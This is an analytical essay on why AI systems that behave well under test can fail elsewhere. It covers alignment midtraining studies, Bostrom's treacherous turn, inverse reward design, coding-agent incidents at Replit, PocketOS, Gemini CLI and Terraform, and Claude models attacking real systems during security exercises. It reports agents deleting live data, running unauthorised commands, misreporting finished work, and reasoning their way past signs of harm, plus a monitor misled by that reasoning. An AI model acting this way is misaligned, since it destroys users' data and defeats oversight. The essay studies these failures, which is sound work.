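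*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) built a larger version of the problem. Midtraining comes between a model's general training and its training as an assistant, and some developers use it to teach values through documents. The researchers had models read 190 million tokens (word fragments) about dispatchers who assign ships to trade routes. In some documents the dispatchers followed a charter of seven rules, and in others they maximised profit. The researchers then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit meant choosing the same ship.

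When the motives later conflicted, a model that had read about the charter followed it 90 per cent of the time, and one that had read about profit chose profit 92 per cent of the time. The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. After that, the first model followed the charter 13 per cent of the time, and the second chose profit 46 per cent of the time.

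In CoinRun, examples that distinguished the two goals largely repaired the agent's goal when they made up 2 per cent of the training data, whereas the same share here overturned the intended goal. Both results suggest that the few examples in which two goals conflict can matter far more than the many in which they agree. The second result isn't strictly goal misgeneralisation, since the deciding examples rewarded the unwanted motive, but it suggests that very few mistakes in the training data may be enough to instil such a motive.

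Ordinary conversation did not reveal the change. The charter model knew and endorsed the charter about as often after the 2 per cent contamination as before. In a separate experiment with reinforcement learning, models sometimes quoted the charter in their written reasoning and then picked the profitable ship.

Anthropic researchers also found that the documents a model trains on first can determine what it learns from ambiguous examples. Models trained on identical data about cheese preferences expressed different values in unrelated areas, such as art and transport, depending on which documents they had trained on beforehand. The effect may not extend far. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that training on documents about well-behaved AI changed behaviour close to the training data, but on tests where the model acted as an agent, its results were indistinguishable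 from those of a model that had not trained on such documents.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that the company's models used to blackmail people in up to 96 per cent of runs in one simulated evaluation, and that no model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has done so. Anthropic found that training on dilemmas resembling the evaluation reduced misbehaviour there but not on held-out measures. The improvement carried over to those measures when the training used documents about the model's principles and stories about admirable AIs. Even so, a later post on Anthropic's alignment blog describes new failures in other simulated workplaces, where agents altered records or hid a change to code.

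A model can also drift from its goal during a single task. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found that recent models which kept to their assigned goal when working alone often abandoned it after taking over from a weaker agent that had already done so. Of the models they tested, only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted this.

### Can tests in one context certify another?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a hostile but intelligent AI would behave well under test in order to be released. His argument challenges one response to worries about powerful AI, which the legal scholar John Danaher called the safety test objection when examining Bostrom's work. According to that objection, people can conclude that an AI is safe to release if it behaves well under rigorous tests in a constrained environment.

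Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, replied in Arbital's *Context disaster*, an entry in an online reference work. The title refers to an AI that behaves well during development and does harm once it is more capable or less confined. The argument can be set out in steps:

1. Developers observe a system in one context and want to rely on it in another.
2. Random sampling supports a guarantee only about further samples from the same source. Balls drawn from barrel A give statistical guarantees about barrel A, but not about barrel B.
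3. The contexts differ in ways that affect behaviour, because the system gains options or no longer has to satisfy its testers.
4. Several policies would pass the same tests, and some of them do harm in the new context.
5. Passing the tests therefore does not certify the system for the new context.

The step about barrels applies to any system. As with test miles, 300 random trials without a failure in barrel A can show that failures there are rarer than about 1 in 100, but the calculation does not cover barrel B. The CoinRun and ship dispatcher examples support the claim that different policies can pass the same test, and neither involved an agent that planned to deceive.

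#### More options

Let U be whatever the system's choices maximise, and V what people actually value, with zero meaning the outcome if nobody had switched the system on. Let Π₁ be the plans available during testing and Π₂ the wider set available later. The trouble arises when

- the plan in Π₁ with the highest expected U has an expected V above zero, but
- the plan in Π₂ with the highest expected U has an expected V below zero.

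Yudkowsky's example is an AI that maximises smiles. While it is weak, it can make people smile only by being useful, but with more power it could drug them. The same thing can happen with a very simple machine. Suppose the can-collecting robot earns a point for every can it delivers, and in tests its arm reaches only the floor. Its best plan is to pick up litter. With a longer arm, its best plan may be to empty the office fridge, even though its software and reward have not changed.

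Considering more plans can lead to a better choice even though the chosen plan is more overrated. Suppose each plan's score is its true value plus an independent error, and both follow the same bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of ten plans is overrated by 1.1 on average, and the best of a million by 3.4, but the average true value of the chosen plan rises by the same amount. If a few plans are enormously overrated, however, a wide search will find them, and the plan it selects will be no better on average than one picked at random. So the argument also needs a reason to think that the system's criterion is badly wrong about unusual plans. One such reason is that the criterion was learned from a narrow range of examples, as "move right" was.

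#### Good behaviour because someone is watching

The other change applies to an agent that knows its goals differ from its developers' and expects them to correct it if they find out. Its best plan is to behave as they want until they can no longer stop it. Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn.

Yudkowsky compares this to checking whether someone who offers you a billion-dollar deal is a con man by asking them for five-dollar bills the day before. An honest person and a con man would both hand them over, so the test does not distinguish them.

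Testing is still worthwhile even when it cannot detect a strategic deceiver. Suppose, using invented figures, that a new system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, a 15 per cent chance of being carelessly built, so that it fails each test one time in five, and a 5 per cent chance of being a strategic deceiver that never fails. If it passes 20 independent tests, the chance that it is careless falls to 0.2 per cent. The chance that it is a deceiver rises slightly, to 5.9 per cent, and no number of further tests would reduce it.

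This part of the argument requires a very capable agent, one that can predict its testers' reactions, cares about outcomes beyond the test, and avoids giving itself away. A much simpler policy can also pass testing and fail afterwards. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a toy grid in which guardrails are present during evaluation and absent afterwards. A policy that avoids lava only when the guardrails are there passes every test, then takes a shortcut through the lava once they are gone, even though it has no notion of being watched. A later section covers whether current models behave differently because they believe they are being tested.

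For a failure to become a catastrophe, the system must also be very capable. Waymo could recall its software after its cars passed school buses. But in Yudkowsky's worst cases, the system can prevent its developers from correcting it, so they have to find the fault before it affects the system's behavior.

### Objections and replies

Results in one context are evidence about similar contexts, and Yudkowsky accepts this. Nobody has measured next year's electrons, but physicists confidently expect them to have the same mass. The guarantee by Ben-David and colleagues makes this precise for classifiers by limiting the error in a new setting when the old and new settings are close and one classifier can do well in both. It is hard to know which similarities matter. A CoinRun level with the coin in the middle looks almost exactly like one with the coin at the end. To a person, an expression with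 no unknowns seems easier than one with three, but it was the one Gopher handled badly. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) makes the related point that a single test record can be consistent with several policies that behave very differently elsewhere.

This reply means that tests can't guarantee a policy is harmless, but they are still useful. A developer who varies the test conditions widely, including conditions that seem irrelevant, rules out more of the harmful policies. The lack of a guarantee also doesn't show that failure is likely.

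Developers can also expand deployment in small steps, so that each new context is close to the last and they can fix problems as they appear. Uber resumed testing this way after Tempe, on a one-mile loop at low speed. This approach works well when failures are visible, limited and reversible. But a small step can still add a decisive option, as when a slightly longer arm reaches the fridge. Repairs can also hide a problem. In Yudkowsky's story, programmers correct an AI that has started tickling people to make them smile, and the AI learns from the correction to conceal its next idea. With an agent like that, small steps provide little evidence until it is strong enough to stop pretending. For systems that can't plan this way, I think the objection is largely right.

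Evidence can also come from inside the system. Yudkowsky's argument is about outward behaviour, and he allows that developers might learn more by recording an AI's thoughts from the start, before it could have learned to hide them. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026), researchers trained models to follow one value and predicted how their behaviour would change on others, across 66 values. Predictions based on the models' internal activity were significantly better than those based on written descriptions of the values.

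Evidence from inside a model can also mislead. Someone who examined only the CoinRun agent's critic would have concluded that the agent's goal was to reach the wall, and would have mispredicted what it did next. Written reasoning can mislead in a similar way, as when the dispatcher models quoted the charter before choosing profit.

In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, Danaher compares Bostrom's position to sceptical theism, a religious response to the problem of evil. Sceptical theists hold that seemingly pointless suffering may serve a purpose beyond human understanding, so no amount of it counts against a benevolent God. Danaher worries that if any amount of good behaviour by an AI may likewise conceal a hostile plan, no observation could ever reassure anyone.

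Yudkowsky answers that the suspicion is specific. A con man has an obvious reason to seem trustworthy, whereas the supposed link between malaria and a greater good is strained. That is a fair answer to the charge of general scepticism, but it doesn't establish how likely a deceptive AI is. Behavioural tests barely change that probability, so arguing for a high or low figure requires other evidence, such as how the system was trained or what can be learned from examining its internals.

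### Inverse reward design

Designers write their instructions with particular situations in mind, so the instructions have the same weakness as their tests. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat its written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and only in the environment the designer wrote it for.

In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly, along dirt paths where possible and off the grass. She writes a reward that covers dirt, grass and targets but not lava, because there is none where she expects the robot to work. The robot later comes to a place with lava on the shortest route. If it takes the reward literally, it may drive straight into it.

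The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour she would truly like in the training environment, M′. Let v be the weights she wrote for each type of terrain, and w a candidate for the weights she really has in mind. Let φ(v) be the average amount of each terrain that a robot following v would cross in M′. Then

P(w | v, M′) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ(v)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σᵤ exp(β w·φ(u)).

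P(w) is the robot's initial probability for w, and β is how good the robot assumes the designer, Alice, is at writing rewards. The product w·φ(v) is how much she would like the resulting behaviour if w were her true preference. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward u she could have written. A candidate w therefore gains probability if the behaviour from Alice's reward scores higher under w than the behaviour from the alternatives would have.

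If Alice secretly loved grass, she could have written a reward that served her much better, so the candidate reward that values grass becomes less probable. But M′ contains no lava, so the lava entry is zero in φ(v) and in every φ(u), and the lava weight drops out of the formula. If the robot's initial beliefs about lava were independent of its beliefs about other terrain, Alice's reward does not change them.

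The robot must then plan with this uncertainty, which averaging would discard. Suppose lava could be worth 10 points less than dirt, the same, or 10 points more, with equal probability, and that crossing one square of it saves four steps that each lose 1 point. On average, the short route scores 4 points more than the detour, but in the worst case it scores 6 points less. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot draw several candidate weights from the distribution and choose the route that does best under the least favourable of them, so it goes around the lava.

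They tested this on simulated maps with no lava in training and 5 per cent lava afterwards. Robots using the method entered the lava much less often than robots that took the reward literally. The method also helped when two sensors that had always agreed in training began to disagree, because the robot chose a target that both sensors recognised. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target, which hurt the literal robot's performance. The robot using the method did worse because it had to infer Alice's preferences from behaviour planned on the sorted squares, which are not a simple weighted sum of the raw sensor readings.

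This kind of caution has drawbacks. A robot that avoids lava because nobody mentioned it will also avoid an unmentioned pot of gold, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it should ask the designer instead. The calculation also requires solving many planning problems, and their version handles only rewards that are weighted sums of features. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the true reward need not be one the designer could have written, as long as the robot can assign it a probability. But if none of the robot's candidate rewards is close to what the designer wants, inference will not find it.

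The robot must also have access to M′. That is easy when the training environment is a simulator on the developer's computer, but when a user types an instruction to a software agent, there is usually no record of the situation the user had in mind.

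## Unchecked beliefs of software agents about time, place and state

An instruction such as "delete the old copies" leaves out most of what a software agent needs to know, including which copies are old and whether anyone still uses them. An agent built on a language model infers the rest from text. At each step, a program sends the model a document called its context, and the model replies with a command or a message to the user. The program runs any command, adds the output to the context and sends the updated context back to the model.

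Besides the prompt, the agent's beliefs about its situation come from three sources. Its training data provide general knowledge up to a cut-off date. Tool outputs show what each command printed. Notes and summaries replace the full record of earlier work, because a long task can produce more text than a model can take in at once.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how memory works in OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running software agents. OpenClaw inserts files with the agent's instructions and user profile into the context at every turn. Before it compresses a long conversation, it prompts the agent to save anything important to its memory files. The agent can edit all these files, including its own instructions. A mistaken note such as "backup finished" can therefore outlast the command output that would have contradicted it.

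Even a correct tool output describes the system only as it was when the command ran. According to *Development and production databases*, a page in the documentation of the company Replit, its agent for building web applications reads live data through a read-only copy, which can take a moment to show recent changes. An agent that looks for a new customer record too soon may find nothing and conclude that the app failed to save it.

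### Mistakes about the date

A language model has no clock. If neither the prompt nor a tool supplies the date, the model can only guess it from its training data, and the guess will tend to be too early. Suppose an agent uses a model whose training text ends in January 2026, and on 5 December 2026 a user asks it to renew any security certificate that expires within 30 days. A certificate that expires on 20 December has 15 days left, but the agent assumes the date is 15 January, calculates that the certificate has eleven months left, and does not renew it.

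The same mistake is less dangerous if the task is to delete log files more than 90 days old. The agent deletes only files from before 17 October 2025 and keeps too many. In both cases, it could have found the error by checking the computer's clock.

A model that knows the date can still have outdated knowledge of its tools. Until 4 December 2025, Replit's development databases ran on another company's servers and required an encrypted connection. The current ones run alongside the app and use an unencrypted connection, so code that requires encryption fails with an error. An agent trained mostly on older examples could easily write such code, though the error message would expose the problem.

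Newer knowledge can also be wrong about an older system. Replit now gives each published app a live database separate from the one used for development, but according to its documentation, some older apps may still use one database for both. An agent that has learned only the current arrangement could delete live data from one of these apps, assuming it was test data, and get no error.

### Live system or test copy

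Developers usually keep the production system, which serves real customers, separate from a development or staging copy for testing changes. The same commands work on both, so a delete command looks identical whichever it will affect. Labels help only if the agent interprets them correctly. In Replit's command window, a variable set to "production" describes Replit's own platform, not the user's app or its data.

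Matching database addresses can also be misleading. Under Replit's old system, copying an app also copied the address of its database, so both apps used the same data. In the current system, two projects can show the same development address and still have separate databases. As a better test, Replit recommends looking in the database for a record someone has just created in the live app.

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted live data belonging to SaaStr, a community for software founders that was using the agent to build an app. By SaaStr's account, the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,100 company profiles. SaaStr had not realised that its development work and live data shared one database, which the agent could access directly. After its queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands. Comparing a few rows with the live app would have shown that the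 data were real.

A correct belief might not have saved the data. SaaStr had told the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to change the code. Fortune (2025) reported that, when questioned, the agent admitted to running unauthorised commands and panicking at the empty results. The agent also said that the data could not be recovered, but SaaStr later recovered it. SaaStr treats that statement as deception, but it could plausibly have been an unsupported guess, since the agent lacked access to Replit's documentation on backups. Trying the recovery function would have shown whether the data could be recovered.

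A mistake about the reach of a command led to another deletion, on 24 April 2026, at PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this sequence:

1. The coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the staging copy when it found that some login credentials did not match.
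2. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, meaning a block of storage, at the hosting company Railway.
3. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it also allowed deletions.
4. It sent a single delete request. The volume held production data, and the backups stored with it disappeared too.

When asked to explain, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. Looking up which services used the volume would have exposed the mistake.

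Crane calls this explanation a confession, but the agent wrote it afterwards, in answer to a question. A model can produce a plausible account of a mistake even when it doesn't match what led to the command. The agent's statement that it made no check is easier to test, because a record of its commands would show any check it made.

Railway later recovered the data. Its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. It adds that deletions through the route the agent used were immediate, while deletions on Railway's website could be undone for 48 hours. Abdelwahab argues that agents often misunderstand the difference between production and staging. That may be true, but PocketOS staff were also wrong about the token, and a person with the same belief about the volume could have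 sent the same request.

### What an earlier command did

Agents also make mistakes about the results of their own commands. In July 2025 the product manager Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, to rename a folder and move its contents into a new subfolder. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, the agent correctly noted that it could not rename the folder it was working in and proposed to create a new folder and move the files there. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if the folder existed.

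According to the database's entry on *Gemini CLI*, the moves overwrote all but one of the files. This can happen because a move command may treat the name of a missing folder as a new name for the file. The first file takes that name, and each later file replaces the one before it. Listing the contents of the parent folder before the first move would have shown that the new folder was missing.

The agent's later explanation was still wrong about the files. It wrote that the moves had sent them "to an unknown location", according to a passage a reader quoted in the online discussion of anuraag2601's *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*. If the moves overwrote the files, most of them no longer existed.

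A user of Cursor reported a similar loss of 883 files in *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*. The agent wrote a renaming script for the bash command shell, but the script ran in zsh. The two shells normally store matched text under different names, so a script written for one can produce blank or identical file names in the other. Printing the planned names before renaming the files would have revealed the problem.

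Even rare errors of this kind can matter in long tasks. If one command in 200 fails without the agent noticing, a task of 100 commands has a 39 per cent chance of including at least one such failure.

#### The Terraform deletion

Terraform creates cloud servers, databases and networks from configuration files. It lists what it has created in a state file and uses that list to determine what it manages. On the evening of 26 February 2026, Alexey Grigorev, who runs online data courses, was using Terraform through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up a new website.

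Grigorev explains in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* that he had added the website to the same Terraform project as his live course platform, although Claude had advised him to keep them separate. He was working on a new laptop, and the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated everything as missing and planned to build it all again. In Rootly's interview about the incident, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he says he had expected five or six new resources and saw about a hundred. The agent had already begun to create them because he had turned off its permission prompts.

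Grigorev stopped the agent and asked why there were so many. It correctly explained that Terraform had no record of the existing system. At this point the only damage was some duplicate resources. He told the agent to delete the duplicates and leave production alone, then fetched an archive with the old state file from his other computer.

The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder without Grigorev noticing, and this replaced the new state file with the one for production. It was having trouble deleting the duplicates one at a time, so it proposed Terraform's destroy command, which deletes everything listed in the state file. Grigorev thought this sounded sensible and let it go ahead. The command deleted the whole production system, including the live database, which held two and a half years of coursework. Amazon's cloud service recovered the database 24 hours later from a copy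 that Grigorev could not see in his account.

The agent falsely believed that the state file listed only the duplicates, which would have been true earlier that evening. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, attributes the loss to a setup mistake on the new laptop that confused the automation about what was real. That mistake started the chain of events, but the missing file alone led only to duplicates. The deletion happened because the correct file, which listed the live database, had been restored. Terraform can print a list of what a destroy command would remove, and that list would have included the database.

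Grigorev had false beliefs too. He thought that the state file was in shared online storage and that the nightly backups would survive if he lost the database. He doesn't blame the agent, and says he would not have unpacked the production file and then run the destroy command if he had been working by hand. That is believable, because he would have known what he had just unpacked, whereas he lost track of that step by delegating both.

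### Reports of success

People who delegate work to an agent usually rely on its report that the work is finished. Shapira and colleagues gave six OpenClaw agents email accounts, a chat service and control of their own virtual machines, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. In several cases, an agent reported a task as complete when the state of the system contradicted the report.

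In one case, a researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep a secret and later to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. With the researcher's approval, it wiped its local email setup instead and reported that the secret was gone. Ash's owner could still see the email in the online mailbox, which the local deletion had not affected. Checking that mailbox would have exposed the error, but Ash had just removed its own access to the account.

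The false report spread. The next day, Ash published a post saying that such "nuclear options" work. Another agent later put Ash on a list of offenders for accessing and deleting confidential information, although the information was still in the mailbox.

Other reports were incomplete. When someone asked a different agent for every email received in a 12-hour window, it listed six, and it returned all 18 only after being asked to check again. Ash also responded to a request to watch a file by starting two background programs that would never stop, then announced that the setup was complete. That was true in the narrow sense that the programs were running, but Ash had made a short job permanent.

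These cases show that false reports happen, but not how often, because Shapira and colleagues looked for examples of failure and did not try to estimate rates. They also gave the agents unusually broad powers and did not follow OpenClaw's security advice. Ash ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, so its mistakes are weak evidence of how often newer models would make the same ones.

Nolan reports a related finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Half of the AI-written solutions that passed a prominent coding test would have failed human review because of their quality. This is a reason to doubt that passing a test proves good work, but it does not measure how often agents misdescribe a system's state.

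The evidence on whether agents notice false or missing preconditions also consists of examples, and they are mixed. Shapira and colleagues saw an agent find and correct wrong assumptions over several hours while it set up an email service. More often, the agents in these incidents recognised a problem only when someone asked about it. Claude explained the missing state file after Grigorev questioned the long list of resources. Ash correctly described what would go wrong if it ran ten sets of background programs like the ones it had started, but it didn't stop the ones already running. An agent may therefore know enough to spot a false assumption and still not do so before acting.

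### Unexamined and misread beliefs

A belief is unchecked if the agent acts on it without looking at anything that could have shown it to be false. If the PocketOS agent's later explanation is right, its guess about the storage volume was unchecked. An agent can also look at relevant evidence and misread it. Flux, another of the OpenClaw agents, saw its own chat messages marked with its user name and concluded that a second copy of itself had written them. It began posting its source code so the two could compare, and took about six minutes to clear up the confusion.

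It is unclear whether the Gemini CLI agent misread an error message or never received one. The agent later wrote that the command to create the folder had probably "failed silently", which would mean that it saw no error and never checked. If the command did print an error, the agent had the evidence in its context and misread it. In the Terraform case, the agent had unpacked the archive itself, so it had a clue in its context that the state file had changed, but Grigorev's account does not show whether it considered what the file now listed.

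An automatic check can catch an unexamined belief by showing the agent the missing evidence before it acts. It helps less when an agent misreads evidence, because the agent can misread the check's result too. Some of the models in the 2026 attacks misread evidence when they considered whether their surroundings were real and reached the wrong answer.

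## How models came to take real systems for simulated ones

In the first seven months of 2026, four Claude models made by Anthropic broke into strangers' computer systems while taking security tests. Their instructions said that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. In fact they could reach the internet, so some of the systems they found were real. Two of the models described the real systems as simulated, while the other two took them to be part of the test without calling them simulated.

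### Capture-the-flag exercises

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, which security specialists also use for training. The organisers hide secret information, called the flag, on a target machine, and the player has to break in and find it using any method that works. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company runs these exercises to learn what a model can do before releasing it, and leaves out the filters that normally block attacks because they would hide the model's abilities. Breaking in is the right thing to do during the exercise, but a model that can't tell where the exercise ends could do serious harm by attacking a computer outside it.

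The security company Irregular built all four exercises. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the test machines were connected to the live internet. The prompts also set no limits on where to look for the flag. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* adds that in one exercise, the instructions gave the target's addresses inside the test network. This is consistent with the lack of limits, since telling a model where the target is doesn't forbid it from looking elsewhere.

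CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports that some security specialists criticised the companies for not designing their test environments securely. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. The open connection explains how the models could reach real systems, but not why they attacked them. The problem wasn't confined to Claude. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's report that one of its models exploited a real website in an Irregular test after mistaking it for part of the simulation.

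According to Irregular, incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Most runs never left the test network, so this figure doesn't show how often a model that reached the internet would misjudge its surroundings. When Anthropic replayed one model's attempt to work out where it was, the model usually reached the wrong conclusion.

### The four incidents

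The earliest incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. It recognised that it could no longer do the task and tried to end the session, but a fault in Anthropic's test software prevented this. It tried to give up seven more times. Between these attempts, it gained access to the internet, took control of another organisation's machine, changed its settings and read one person's personal information. The run ended when the model used up its allowance of text.

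Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user in a fictional company's chat application. It attacked the right target for about 1,800 actions without success, then searched more widely and found a real company with almost the same name. Irregular had thought the name was invented. The model downloaded the email addresses of the company's users, read private data and deleted an account, and stopped only when the company's system no longer responded. The same company was attacked in four runs of this exercise.

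Claude Mythos 5 had to hack another fictional company. It decided to publish a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software, and spent most of its 1,881 actions trying. It needed an email address to open an account, so it looked for a phone number, and then for money to pay for one. It eventually found a free email service and published the package, which PyPI removed within an hour. By then 15 outside systems had installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One scanner leaked its login details, and the model used them to enter that company's live database. The session timed out while the model was preparing another package.

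The remaining incident involved an unreleased research model about as capable as Mythos 5. The test environment automatically shut down the model's target machine after 24 hours, mid-task. The model searched for it, tested whether the internet it had reached was real, and concluded that it was in a replica. It scanned about 9,000 addresses, mistook nearby machines for other contestants' targets, and broke into one belonging to an unrelated company. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped. In July, Anthropic cautiously suggested that this fitted a pattern of newer models responding better. But when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model usually carried on, so the stop may have been luck.

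Anthropic found three of the incidents in July by searching 141,006 test runs, and the fourth in August among records that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious. Nearly all the evidence about the models' reasoning comes from Anthropic, which built them. METR agreed to carry out an independent investigation. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that METR's November report on Anthropic's research is separate from that investigation.

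### The date and the certificates

Each model writes out its reasoning before it acts, and Mythos 5's reasoning shows that it considered the correct explanation, that the systems were real. Shortly after it decided to publish the package, it noticed that PyPI's sign-up page had protection against bots and wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". Before its next action, it added that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be an attack on real people and not acceptable. It then concluded that the systems were simulated, for two main reasons. It did not recognise the certificate authorities (the organisations that vouch for a website's identity) behind its connections, and the systems it reached gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that someone had staged them.

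The certificates were genuine and the year was 2026. In both arguments, the model treated the end of its training data as the present, so the real world looked slightly futuristic, with later dates and unfamiliar names. By Bayes' rule, an observation suggests a simulation only if it is more likely in a simulation than in reality. A real computer in 2026 almost certainly shows 2026, while a simulated one could show any year. The date was therefore, if anything, slight evidence that the system was real.

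The research model made a similar mistake when it considered whether the true date was earlier and the whole test was running in a sealed copy of the world set to a later date.

Once Mythos 5 had concluded that it was in a simulation, it interpreted new evidence to fit. After finding many real internet addresses, it wrote that the simulation was very elaborate. When it came across a real cryptocurrency payment service, it considered whether there was a button for simulating payments. It took the security scanners that installed its package to be scripted actors. A perfect replica of the internet would look exactly like the internet, so no observation could count against it. But such a replica is very unlikely, because somebody would have to copy a large part of the internet for one exercise. The other explanation, that the systems were real, required only a misconfigured network, which is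 common.

Some evidence supported the model's conclusion. According to the prompt, the model was in a simulation without internet access. Such exercises also commonly include realistic details, so a website's convincing appearance was weak evidence that it was real. A document in the exercise also suggested that a user at the fictional company regularly installed a package that did not yet exist on PyPI. Anthropic isn't sure whether publishing that package was the intended solution, but considers it plausible. If it was, a player would expect the organisers to have built a fake PyPI.

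In July, Anthropic wrote that the models had arguably been reasonable to believe that real systems were simulated. Even then, it thought a human player would probably have realized from the lengths Mythos 5 went to that this was no longer just a test. In September, it withdrew the suggestion that this belief was reasonable and said it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about the models' beliefs from what they had written. It now calls the problem biased reasoning, meaning that the models read evidence selectively in ways that justified what they were already doing.

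### The same evidence out of context

To test for this bias, Anthropic showed a separate copy of Mythos 5 the output of each command in the run, by itself, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. It then compared the answers with what Mythos 5 had written during the run. Anthropic did the same for the research model, but only for the part of the run where that model was trying to work out where it was.

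| How the model read the evidence | Mythos 5 (%) | Research model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copies: sign of a real system | 79 | 66 |
| During the run: sign of a real system | 1 | 31 |
| During the run: sign of a simulation | 72 | 38 |
| During the run: ambiguous | – | 24 |
| During the run: no view stated | 27 | 7 |

Mythos 5 could evidently recognise signs of a real system, but the gap between 79 and 1 per cent overstates its bias. Anthropic asked the separate copies a direct question, but counted Mythos 5's reasoning only if it raised the matter unprompted. The copies also had not read the prompt, which said the network was sealed, so they should have needed less evidence to conclude that the system was real.

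Suppose a player starts out 99 per cent sure that the prompt is right and the internet is simulated, and every clue is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After seven independent clues, the chance that the internet is real is 56 per cent, and after ten it is 91 per cent. The clues were not fully independent, since anyone who could fake one website convincingly could probably fake others, so the probability would rise more slowly than this. But Mythos 5 took more than a thousand actions after reaching the internet, and its stated view barely changed.

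The comparison is fairer for the research model, because it was openly debating the question. It wrote about 50,000 tokens on the question and ran tests, with mixed results. One security certificate exactly matched the published fingerprint of the genuine one. But a well-known public storage folder seemed to be missing, and one reply came back in 0.155 seconds, which the model considered far too fast for a real connection. The reply time was weak evidence, since many ordinary websites answer that quickly.

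In 75 per cent of Anthropic's replays of this debate, the model concluded that it was in a simulation, so the original mistake was typical of how it handled this evidence. The replays don't show whether the bias came from a drive to finish the task or from too much trust in the prompt, since both were present in every replay.

The model's later answers suggest that it applied a double standard. Anthropic told the model that it had treated signs of a simulation as decisive while explaining away signs of reality, and asked whether that was biased. The model agreed at least partly in every response and fully in 60 per cent. In 28 per cent, it also changed its mind and decided that the internet was real. These admissions are weaker evidence than the replays, because the question was leading and language models often agree with criticism.

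Other language models graded most of this text by sorting it into categories, and Anthropic's staff could check only some of their work. If a grader is too strict or too lenient, the error affects every rate it produces. Anthropic therefore has more confidence in comparisons that use the same grader under different conditions than in any single percentage. The comparison between 79 and 1 per cent does not quite meet that standard, because one figure comes from answers to a question and the other from a classification of unprompted reasoning. The reasoning a grader reads can also mislead it. When Anthropic tried one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 record, the monitor classified the activity as allowed because the model had repeatedly stated that nothing was real.

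### How the admission of harm faded

Anthropic also cut off the Mythos 5 record at many points and asked the model at each one whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, at about action 70, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in roughly 88 per cent of answers. The rate stayed near 60 per cent until about action 170, then fell to about 15 per cent by action 250. It was close to zero by the time the model published the package, around action 1,400.

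If the model had simply been following the evidence, the rate should have risen as it encountered more of the real internet. But the model also reread its own reasoning before each step, and by action 250 that reasoning had called the surroundings simulated many times. A long record of having acted on the belief may have done more to sustain it than anything the model observed.

The pattern also depended on how the system managed the record. Twice in this run, the system replaced earlier text with a summary. After the first summary, at about action 870, the rate of admission dropped from 5–25 per cent to nearly zero. After the second, at about action 1,690, the rate jumped to around 40 per cent and then settled near 30. Nothing about the internet had changed at either point. A summary can apparently strengthen or weaken a false belief, depending on what it leaves out.

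Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm more often when Anthropic described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read (27 per cent of answers, compared with 13 per cent in the ordinary version of the question). It admitted harm slightly less often just after a dangerous action (13 per cent) than after other actions (17 per cent), but that difference is too small to support a firm conclusion.

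When the model conceded some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was going ahead. In 56 per cent of these cases, the model withdrew the concession and said that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or cut back what it was doing in only 7 per cent of cases. In one exchange, it first put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent. When challenged, it called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2 per cent, although it had no new evidence.

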